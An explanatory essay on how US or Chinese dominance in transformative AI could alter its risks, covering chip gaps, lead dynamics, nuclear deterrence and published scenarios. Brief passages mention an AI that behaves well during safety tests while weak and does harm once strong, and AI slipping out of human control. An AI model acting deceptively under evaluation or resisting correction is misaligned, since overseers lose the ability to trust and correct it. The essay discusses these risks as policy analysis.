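# Whether Chinese or Other Great-Power Dominance Would Change the Risks of Transformative AI, and Why Writers Disagree

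## The question, its terms and its origins

Governments and companies, above all in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The United States is currently ahead by a matter of months. If the technology turns out as powerful as its developers expect, the leading country may become much stronger than all others, and writers disagree about how much it matters which country that is. Would the technology be more dangerous if China or some third power led instead of the United States? Could the added danger make the technology less worth developing? Someone who looks forward to cures for disease and an end to poverty might still give them up, or wait longer for them, to avoid a government that nobody could ever remove.

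Most of the literature is about China, specifically the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules the country and is distinct from the Chinese people and culture. The worries also apply to other states. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026), a US security journal, warns that either China's Great Firewall, which controls what people can reach online, or ECHELON, an American system for monitoring global communications, could be used to violate civil rights and suppress dissent.

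### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, many ordinary systems in factories and offices could collectively meet it. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term used more often in policy debates is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches people at most such tasks.

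A singularity is a period of very fast change that begins when AI improves itself and outstrips human ability. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning behind the idea in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguishing human-level AI from "AI+", which is smarter than the smartest person, and "AI++", which exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument that AI+ leads to AI++ comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that designs better than people do can therefore build a still better designer, which can do the same.

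For this to work, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Fifty rounds of 10 per cent each multiply ability more than a hundredfold. In Chalmers's own example of how the argument might fail, a 10 per cent gain makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next round, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain is then about 21 per cent, and there is no explosion. This difference also matters greatly for international politics. A country a few months ahead may draw away from its rivals if the gains stay proportionate, but the rivals catch up if the gains shrink in this way.

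Some writers use "singularity" differently. The economist James Miller, in *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, defines it as a threshold at which enhanced intelligence radically remakes civilisation, and he includes genetically enhanced people as well as machines. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that some thinkers in China's army expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human minds can no longer keep up with the pace of combat (CNAS, 2017). Combat could reach that point without any machine redesigning itself.

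Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, whether or not those aims are good. A well-aligned system controlled by a brutal government does what that government wants. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

A country's lead is how far its best AI is ahead of another's, usually given in months. Dominance means that one state can settle the main questions of world politics over others' objections. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

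A dominant country might produce any of three outcomes. In a prosperous outcome, it becomes very rich through AI and gains influence mainly by trade, investment and example. In a peaceful outcome, it does not use or threaten force to change borders or governments, whatever its strength. In a militarily dominant outcome, it can defeat or disarm any rival without unacceptable losses, and can therefore coerce other countries. These outcomes can overlap. Military dominance is defined by what a country is able to do, so a country that could disarm every rival might still be peaceful, at least for a while.

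### Who leads, and whether anyone is in control

Writers often confuse the question of which state gets advanced AI first with the question of whether anybody in any state controls the resulting AI. Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, was answering the first when he called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the race idea, includes his remark and an answer to the second question from Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They report that officials in Washington keep asking them who is winning the race between the United States and China, and that they reply "artificial intelligence is winning".

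Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "existential threat." In national security, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains, it can mean that a country loses its powers, with the disadvantages that follow. In writing about AI risk, it usually means human extinction or something close to it. Two people can therefore agree that AI is an existential threat when one fears losing power to China and the other fears that AI will cause human extinction.

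In the summary of an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) separated the question of power from that of accident. A state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months could speed up its research so much that rivals fell many technological generations behind, perhaps far enough for it to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. The risk of accident was that an AI might behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was strong. They gave accident special weight because survivors of even a catastrophic nuclear war could probably rebuild, whereas AI systems that killed billions would be unlikely to leave survivors. But they also named permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of a national monopoly on AI.

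The questions are distinct but related. Shulman and Armstrong noted that an accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to trade some safety for speed. They expected the powers most optimistic about the risk, or most careless about it, to be the most likely to take the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) turned this into an objection to racing at all. The usual case for the United States to race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if these assumptions hold, a race is also more likely to end in great-power war, loss of control or damage to liberal democracy.

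Much depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop. Katzke and Futerman think the countries are actually in a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. A government that expects to keep control of its superintelligence and benefit from being first will not see the situation as a trust dilemma. Writers therefore disagree about racing partly because they disagree about how likely loss of control is.

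If people lose control of transformative AI completely, it hardly matters to those harmed which country's laboratory built it. So which country leads matters most when somebody stays in control, unless some countries are also more likely than others to lose control.

### How the question arose

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, asked the question in nearly its present form in July 2009, after four weeks in China organising a summer school on AGI at Xiamen University. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, Goertzel (2009) thought the country had a real chance. Its economy was still growing in a world recession, its universities taught advanced mathematics well, skilled labour was cheap, and the central government could quickly put a great deal of money into a technology it valued. Chinese funders had also never been through an "AI winter", a period when money and interest leave the field. The obstacles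 were narrow university courses, little experience of managing complex software projects, workplaces where people hesitated to criticise their superiors, and isolation from foreign colleagues. Goertzel thought China might leapfrog everyone if it could attract enough foreign experts.

The prospect did not much worry Goertzel. The younger Chinese he met seemed international in outlook, and he wanted all AGI work, in Xiamen or elsewhere, released as open-source code so that no government would own it exclusively. He did think it would be dangerous for any government to take the first AGI for its own narrow ends, and he acknowledged that nothing could guarantee safety. Open-source release mainly addresses who owns an AGI, not whether people can control it, and it might make control harder because nobody can recall code that is already public.

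Around the same time, Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. By that reasoning, AI+ was risky for the US government, but Chinese AI+ would be far riskier. Chalmers retold the story in a 2010 interview for the podcast Philosophy Bites, this time as a choice between an American singularity and a Chinese one. He was reporting the view that came out of the discussion and did not argue for it himself.

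The exchange fills one endnote of a long paper, but it bears on one of the paper's main conclusions. Chalmers judged that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be a lack of motivation, because people might decide not to build the technology. The West Point argument gives a reason why a government would build it anyway, however dangerous it thought the technology was. The argument works only if the foreign power really would go ahead.

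Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012) does not seem to single out a Chinese singularity. A machine-written abstract lists military competition between nations among the pressures towards hasty use of unsafe AI, but names no country. *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson, describes one scenario with a single "ultra AI" and another with an economy full of emulated human brains, and does not mention China either. Miller does mention China in the essay that introduced the book's ideas to a general audience, but in a discussion of embryo editing. There he applies the West Point argument to people instead of machines. He expects that if only Chinese eight-year-olds were regularly mastering calculus, the United States would almost certainly do anything it could to raise its own children's IQ.

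Until 2017, this was discussed only by enthusiasts and a few academics. Chalmers, who took the idea more seriously than most philosophers did, said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The discussion widened when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. According to Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the plan set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and aimed for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and application by 2030. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017. That may well be when the fear began to figure in policy, though the reasoning behind it was at least seven years old. By December, Axios' *The war to create the singularity* (2017) had raised the question of which country and which laboratory would be first to develop superhuman intelligence.

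Talk of a race spread much further after 2022. The US government restricted China's access to advanced chips that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. According to Transformer, three beliefs then became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Industry helped to spread these beliefs. The idea also appeared in military education. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, treated superintelligence as a military revolution.

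Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", but he also asked whether people would avoid destroying themselves along the way. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) compared the contest to both the nuclear arms race and the space race, and that summer the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance. In September, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) examined the race in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* for RAND, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Is China Winning the Technological Arms Race?* described "If we don't build it, China will" as the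 rallying cry of companies and governments, but questioned that framing.

It is less clear that China is pursuing the same goal. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative (unrelated to Chalmers's AI+), is about spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and it has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. Published plans are decent evidence of priorities, but they would not reveal a secret programme, priorities can change, and a country could end up leading a singularity without aiming for one.

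### Five routes

Which country leads in AI could change the danger in five ways. The first depends on whether the country can convert its lead into power. A country that is months ahead in AI is not yet dominant, and it may never be if it cannot turn better models into wealth or weapons. How it would use that power is a separate question, since a state strong enough to coerce everyone may trade with them instead.

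The third route is control of AI. Governments and companies in one country may take more care than those in another, or have more time to take it. The fourth is the duration of rule. AI could help a government watch its subjects, replace disloyal officials and outlast every opponent, which raises the possibility of lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. The last route is values and sharing, meaning whose aims the leading systems serve and how much of the benefit reaches everyone else.

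Some routes matter more in some futures than in others. If a lead in AI never becomes power, the leading country's intentions towards other countries matter much less. If people lose control of AI altogether, a government's plans for how long to rule and whom to share with no longer matter.

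## How a lead in AI could become economic and military dominance

A country turns a lead in AI into power in stages. Better models speed up research, then firms and armed forces adopt the results, and this gives the country more economic output or better weapons. As of late 2026, the United States is ahead in the early stages, while China has large advantages in the later ones.

### Where the two countries stand

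By most estimates, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the research group Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on an index combining many tests, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

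Other measures show a smaller gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released only four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed". After DeepSeek launched its V4.1 Flash model in September, Bloomberg Intelligence found a difference of only 3 per cent in benchmark scores, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two models can have similar scores on one test and still be months apart on harder work.

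The gap in chips is much wider. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a processor from sitting idle. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

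Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, had reached a similar result in December 2025 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He calculated that Huawei would make 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share would fall to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips faster and making more of them. These figures come from his most generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, though people often quote them as a central forecast. His middle estimate was under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

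Chinese companies have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The present total is only about a fifth of what Nvidia will produce this year. Much of it is also vulnerable to US restrictions. Rented remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling for another fifth, as Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports, and the US government has just tightened its rules on renting.

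The shortage limits China's data centres too. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026, updated 6 November). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts that at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow too. American companies are also spending far more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest US cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

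China's advantages are in electricity and manufacturing. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity. It also leads the world in installing industrial robots. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, expects energy to decide the whole contest. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, disagrees, because electricity is of little use for AI without chips. Xataka's account of Horinger supports Qian, since chips, not power, limit the site. Heffernan's argument would be stronger if Chinese chip production caught up, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030.

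### From better models to power

A country with better AI models can use them first for research, including research on AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AI companies' heavy reliance on coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that overall technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

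Research mostly produces designs, though, and somebody still has to build and use them. In a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. The government would still need factories and production processes, and its armed forces would have to settle thousands of details before they could fight with the drones. The people making these decisions want different things, and each knows things the others do not. Fearon doubts that a more intelligent machine would solve these problems.

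Firms have a similar problem with cost. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, points out that AGI adds to a country's power only if it can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this will sometimes prove unworkable. For that reason CNAS does not expect dominance to follow automatically for whichever country builds AGI first. It proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

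- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from all this.

A country can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it. The first country to rely on a powerful AI system may also be the first to lose control of one. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on American society, because a country in turmoil at home would struggle to use what it had invented. The information mechanism is also uncertain. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever view its owner chose. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already have. If so, a leading country could weaken its rivals this way but would struggle to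 win them over, and its own public would be exposed to the same propaganda.

CNAS calls its analysis informed speculation. Its framework is useful mainly because it separates questions that people treat as one when they talk about "winning the race." For instance, the United States could lead in models without gaining the most from growth. CFR likewise argues that the countries with the best models will not necessarily benefit most economically from AI.

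### What a 12-month lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on how fast the technology is moving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A country with a 12-month lead is therefore 8 times as capable if capability doubles every 4 months, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every 24 months. At today's estimated lead of 6.5 months, the leader would be roughly 3.1 times as capable at the faster rate and 1.2 times at the slower one.

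The example treats capability as a single quantity, but nobody knows what being 8 times as capable would mean in a war or a market. When a task needs only a certain level of ability, a lead may be worth nothing if both countries have reached that level, but even a ratio of 1.4 could matter a great deal if only the leader has. The number of AI systems a country can run at once also matters, and that depends on its chips.

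The example also assumes that both countries improve at the same rate, but in practice the ratio between them could rise or fall. If the leader's better models shortened its doubling time to 3 months while the rival's stayed at 4, an eightfold advantage would become sixteenfold within a year. But the rival can also catch up by copying. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, which by itself would give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is half that, which the institute attributes to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another laboratory's model. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

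### When a lead feeds on itself

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead becomes permanent. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance. He developed the idea as a counterpart to decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2014. A country might have a decisive economic advantage without ever trying to dominate anyone.

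Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware. At first the leader has a head start from outside causes, which then fades. If there are enough chips to go round, what happens next depends on two equations:

```
change in quality gap    = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap
change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap  + λz × deployment gap
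```

The two λs are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes, as followers imitate the leader and markets fill up. At −0.14 a year, half the gap disappears in about five years. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how strongly having better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. Otherwise, they widen.

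In Sytsma's model, a lead can grow in two ways. In an intelligence explosion, λx is positive, so a lead in quality grows by itself. In what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, both gaps would close if left alone, but use and improvement reinforce each other faster than imitation can close the gaps. One of his examples sets both λs at −0.2 and the feedback terms, β and ρ, at 0.9. The product of the feedback terms is 0.81 and the product of the λs is 0.04, so the follower falls further behind. In his "scaling wall" example, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The feedback product is 0.005 and the product of the λs is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

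A shortage of chips creates another route to dominance. It slows the leader at first, because the leader cannot deploy more AI than its hardware allows. But the shortage can also protect the lead, since the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If μ measures how strongly a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware, and λh describes how the hardware gap changes on its own, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). This route best fits the present contest, in which American companies have far more chips and are investing over seven times as much.

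Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A gap that large would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. These are the results when investment responds quickly to higher productivity:

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
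|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changed whether the gap closed, but mainly made the gap larger in runs where it widened. When investment responded slowly, fewer runs reached the 100-fold mark, but the pattern was similar. If the model is right, whether the American lead is six months or nine matters less than whether the feedback is strong enough to widen a lead at all.

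However, these percentages depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. λx could vary from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs make up 96 per cent of the ones that reached the 100-fold mark. β and ρ could take any value from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says no historical evidence exists for either. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. The model is much more useful for working out what a permanent lead would require than for estimating how likely one is.

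Sytsma tested whether a follower could still limit the leader's advantage by acting once the leader was 5 times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its hardware investment. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this policy kept the gap below 100-fold in 93 per cent of cases that would otherwise have reached that level. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in only 12 per cent.

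### How quickly AI spreads

If a flywheel depends on wide use, the speed of adoption matters a great deal. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used throughout an economy. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 post in the ChinAI newsletter, Ding says they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics, where few people were looking for a revolution. He was responding to Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, in which a government can field a new military capability within weeks.

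Ding also thinks that China is worse than the United States at spreading technology, a weakness he calls its "diffusion deficit". China has strong cloud computing companies, for example, but its businesses use the cloud at only half the American rate. In *The AI Balance of Power*, by contrast, Adam Segal of CFR describes a comprehensive Chinese plan to move civilian technology into the military, and counts the stable relationship between the state and its technology firms as an advantage. But Ding's research found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the military and industry. Official plans are weak evidence of what armies do, so Ding's view is better supported on this point. Still, China's lead in industrial robots suggests that its diffusion deficit does not extend to every technology.

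Slow adoption could cancel a lead in models. Suppose the leader has a new model 12 months before its rival but takes five years to deploy it across its army, while the rival takes three. The rival would then finish a year earlier.

The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may help with its own adoption. An AI agent can rewrite a company's software and might also plan the company's reorganisation, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Segal adds that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, countries that are behind may never catch up. Ding accepts that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redefine their own jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI work. Ding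 argues that if three engineers at a leading AI company needed that much adjustment, a whole economy or army will need far more.

That seems right for today's systems, but it is weaker evidence about much better ones, which might need less cleaning up and could take over some of the reorganising. Even then, software would probably change much faster than anything that depends on new factories, trained soldiers or public consent, so an AI leader might gain an advantage in cyberattacks years before it gained one in ships.

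### Why factories may favour China

Once a good design exists, the advantage may pass to whoever can build it in quantity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that if American and Chinese AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its large industrial base, he argued, this could give China a commanding lead in everything. McGuire thinks the United States is clearly ahead only in computing power, and that China is equal or better in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Qian thinks lists like this overstate China's strengths. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

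Amodei was describing a China that had caught up, but the argument can hold even if Chinese models lag, because designs are easier to copy or steal than factories are to build. A country six months behind in AI may have a rival's drone design soon after the rival does, but a country without the factories could not build them in six months. Fearon, who does not single out China, similarly suspects that the biggest military effects of AGI will go to whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that this will depend more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI.

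China's shortage of computing power weakens its industrial advantage, because automated factories and autonomous weapons need computing power too. Its industrial base would matter most if the best AI turned out to be cheap to run and easy to copy, because production capacity would then be the scarce resource. If advanced AI remains expensive and its owners can keep it secret, the American lead in chips will probably matter more. The evidence so far is mixed, since Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips but have not caught up.

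### Whether a lead can overcome nuclear weapons

Wealth used to turn into military power fairly directly, because a rich country could afford a bigger army. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke this connection, since a state that has them can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares earlier conflicts between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and says conflict is now more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Being 100 times richer does not help much if the other side is bidding for its survival.

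To escape this, a state leading in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or stop almost every weapon that survived. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could make this possible, either by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. Shulman and Armstrong's scenario of a state safely disarming its rivals depends on a capability of this kind.

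Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain a terrible gamble. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a realistic rehearsal, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds. The defender can make the strike harder with cheap decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but probably only for a while, and the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

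Fearon thinks a perfect defence against nuclear attack would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusts its missiles can use other means, such as underwater drones or small bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. He points out that drug smugglers get large quantities past determined governments. He admits that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat all these measures, but such an AI would raise more serious problems than nuclear strategy.

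Most of Fearon's countermeasures take years to put in place, and a government has to know that it needs them. They would work well against AI that improved steadily in public view, but less well against a secret breakthrough. The attacker would also need time to build the sensors and interceptors, and others might notice. For a surprise to succeed, the attacker would have to go from design to working weapons faster than its rival could notice and respond, and Ding and Fearon expect the longest delays at that stage of the chain.

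The lead would also have to last that long. Rendall and colleagues note the argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible but needs several unlikely things to happen together: very fast progress, equally fast production, good secrecy and a rival that does not react. However, Sytsma cites work by Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson suggesting that such an advantage could also build up gradually, or come from a difference in growth rates alone. If Fearon is right, even a decisive advantage would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear power.

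Believing that a decisive advantage is possible can be dangerous even if nobody can achieve one. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government that fears a disarming strike may be quicker to launch its own weapons in a crisis. Fearon agrees that this is more likely than a planned attack, and that the steps states take to protect their deterrents would be costly and risky.

Fearon's argument does not extend to most countries, since only nine have nuclear weapons. Against the others, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital, he expects better targeting and cyberattacks to matter in much the same way as earlier military inventions did. He mentions that China might use AI to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he thinks AI would generally help defenders more, because attackers have to come out into the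 open. So a country with a large lead in AI might be able to coerce many of the countries its main rival had promised to protect, even if it could not disarm that rival.

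## Prosperous, peaceful and militarily dominant outcomes compared

A country that had turned its lead in AI into power could use that power in very different ways. Even a peaceful leader could do a great deal of harm, because the test for a peaceful outcome rules out only using or threatening force to change borders or governments. A country could cut off its neighbour's supply of minerals and still meet that test.

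A leading power can be rich and restrained, rich and coercive, or militarily strong but poor, and each combination changes the risks from AI differently.

| Combination | Risks it raises | Risks it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, strong and restrained | Dependence on the leader's AI; a later government may drop the restraint | War; pressure on rivals to rush their own AI |
| Rich and coercive through trade | Economic punishment; rival blocs building AI in haste | Invasion and nuclear war |
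| Rich and coercive by force | Conquest; nuclear war on the way there; one government's mistakes with AI reaching everyone | Racing between states, once the leader has won |
| Strong but poor | Early use of force, before richer rivals catch up | Dependence on the leader's trade and technology |

A country could lead militarily without being rich. The Soviet Union matched the American nuclear arsenal with a much smaller economy. AI could have a similar effect if it gave a country a new weapon years before it changed the country's factories. That country would know its advantage might not last, so it would have a reason to use it soon.

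Even conquest would lower the risk from an AI race, because a government with no rivals left could take its time over safety if it wanted to.

### What the leader does in published scenarios

Chatham House, a London think tank, gathered about 20 experts from government, business and academia to discuss a dominant China. Ben Bland, who runs its Asia-Pacific programme, describes the exercise in *How China can muddle through to superpower status* (Semafor, 2026). The organisers used "back-casting", which starts from an imagined future and works backwards to explain it. In this future, China is an unmatched technological and economic superpower by 2036. It has turned its dominance in manufacturing, robotics and AI into unrivalled political power, and it spends its profits on reshaping international rules and institutions in its favour.

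Most participants thought this highly plausible. They listed the usual obstacles, including an ageing population, local government debt, youth unemployment and the lack of a clear successor to Xi Jinping. When the organisers pressed them, most thought that robots and AI could make up for the shrinking workforce, and that export earnings would let Beijing manage its bad debts. However, the scenario assumed that the United States would keep turning inwards and that Europe would fail to act together. Back-casting also requires people to explain a success, which may make it seem more likely than it is.

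In Bland's scenario, China is rich and influential, and there is no conquest. He also thinks today's China has little interest in exporting its ideology or getting entangled abroad. The scenario is close to the prosperous outcome, though China goes beyond setting an example by rewriting the rules for its own benefit.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and extending their lead. American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. The US government uses its advantage to deter aggression and to win concessions from Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster. Chinese hackers have got further into critical infrastructure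 in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there.

Only one of Anthropic's scenarios has a dominant country, the United States. The Chinese scenario is one of near parity, and in model quality it looks much like late 2026. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the policies it recommends. The larger omission is that the American scenario includes no Chinese response to the United States pulling away.

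*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. The original 1990s were prosperous for the United States but fail the test for a peaceful outcome, because American aircraft bombed Serbia in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo.

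A RAND study, *China's Grand Strategy* (2020), described scenarios in which China was triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding by 2050. It judged ascendant and stagnant most likely, because triumph would require three decades with hardly any serious setbacks. Six years later, Bland's participants found something close to triumph plausible within ten years. The difference may reflect changes in China's technology, but the two groups also answered different questions.

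None of these scenarios has China conquering the world, although fear of conquest drives much of the public argument. A warning that China might win can mean at least three things. China might conquer other countries or overthrow their governments. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its institutions and defer to it, as many have done with the United States. Or it might become so strong that nobody could overthrow the CCP. Bland's scenario is about influence, and Anthropic's second scenario adds a regime that uses AI to entrench itself.

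The third meaning depends on what the other side intended. If no foreign government meant to overthrow the CCP, a China that is safe from foreign attack takes nothing from other governments, though its own citizens may lose a great deal. Some American plans do point toward overthrow. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner's strategy seems to require the United States either to intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or to disarm China and overthrow its government. The Chinese government would see an American victory of that kind as conquest.

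### Whether a dominant China would stay peaceful

Scobell and He (2026) complain that American analysts are obsessed with what China can do and pay too little attention to what it intends. The best-known recent study of its intentions, *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025), analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. It concluded that China is a status quo power that cares more about the stability of its regime than about expansion.

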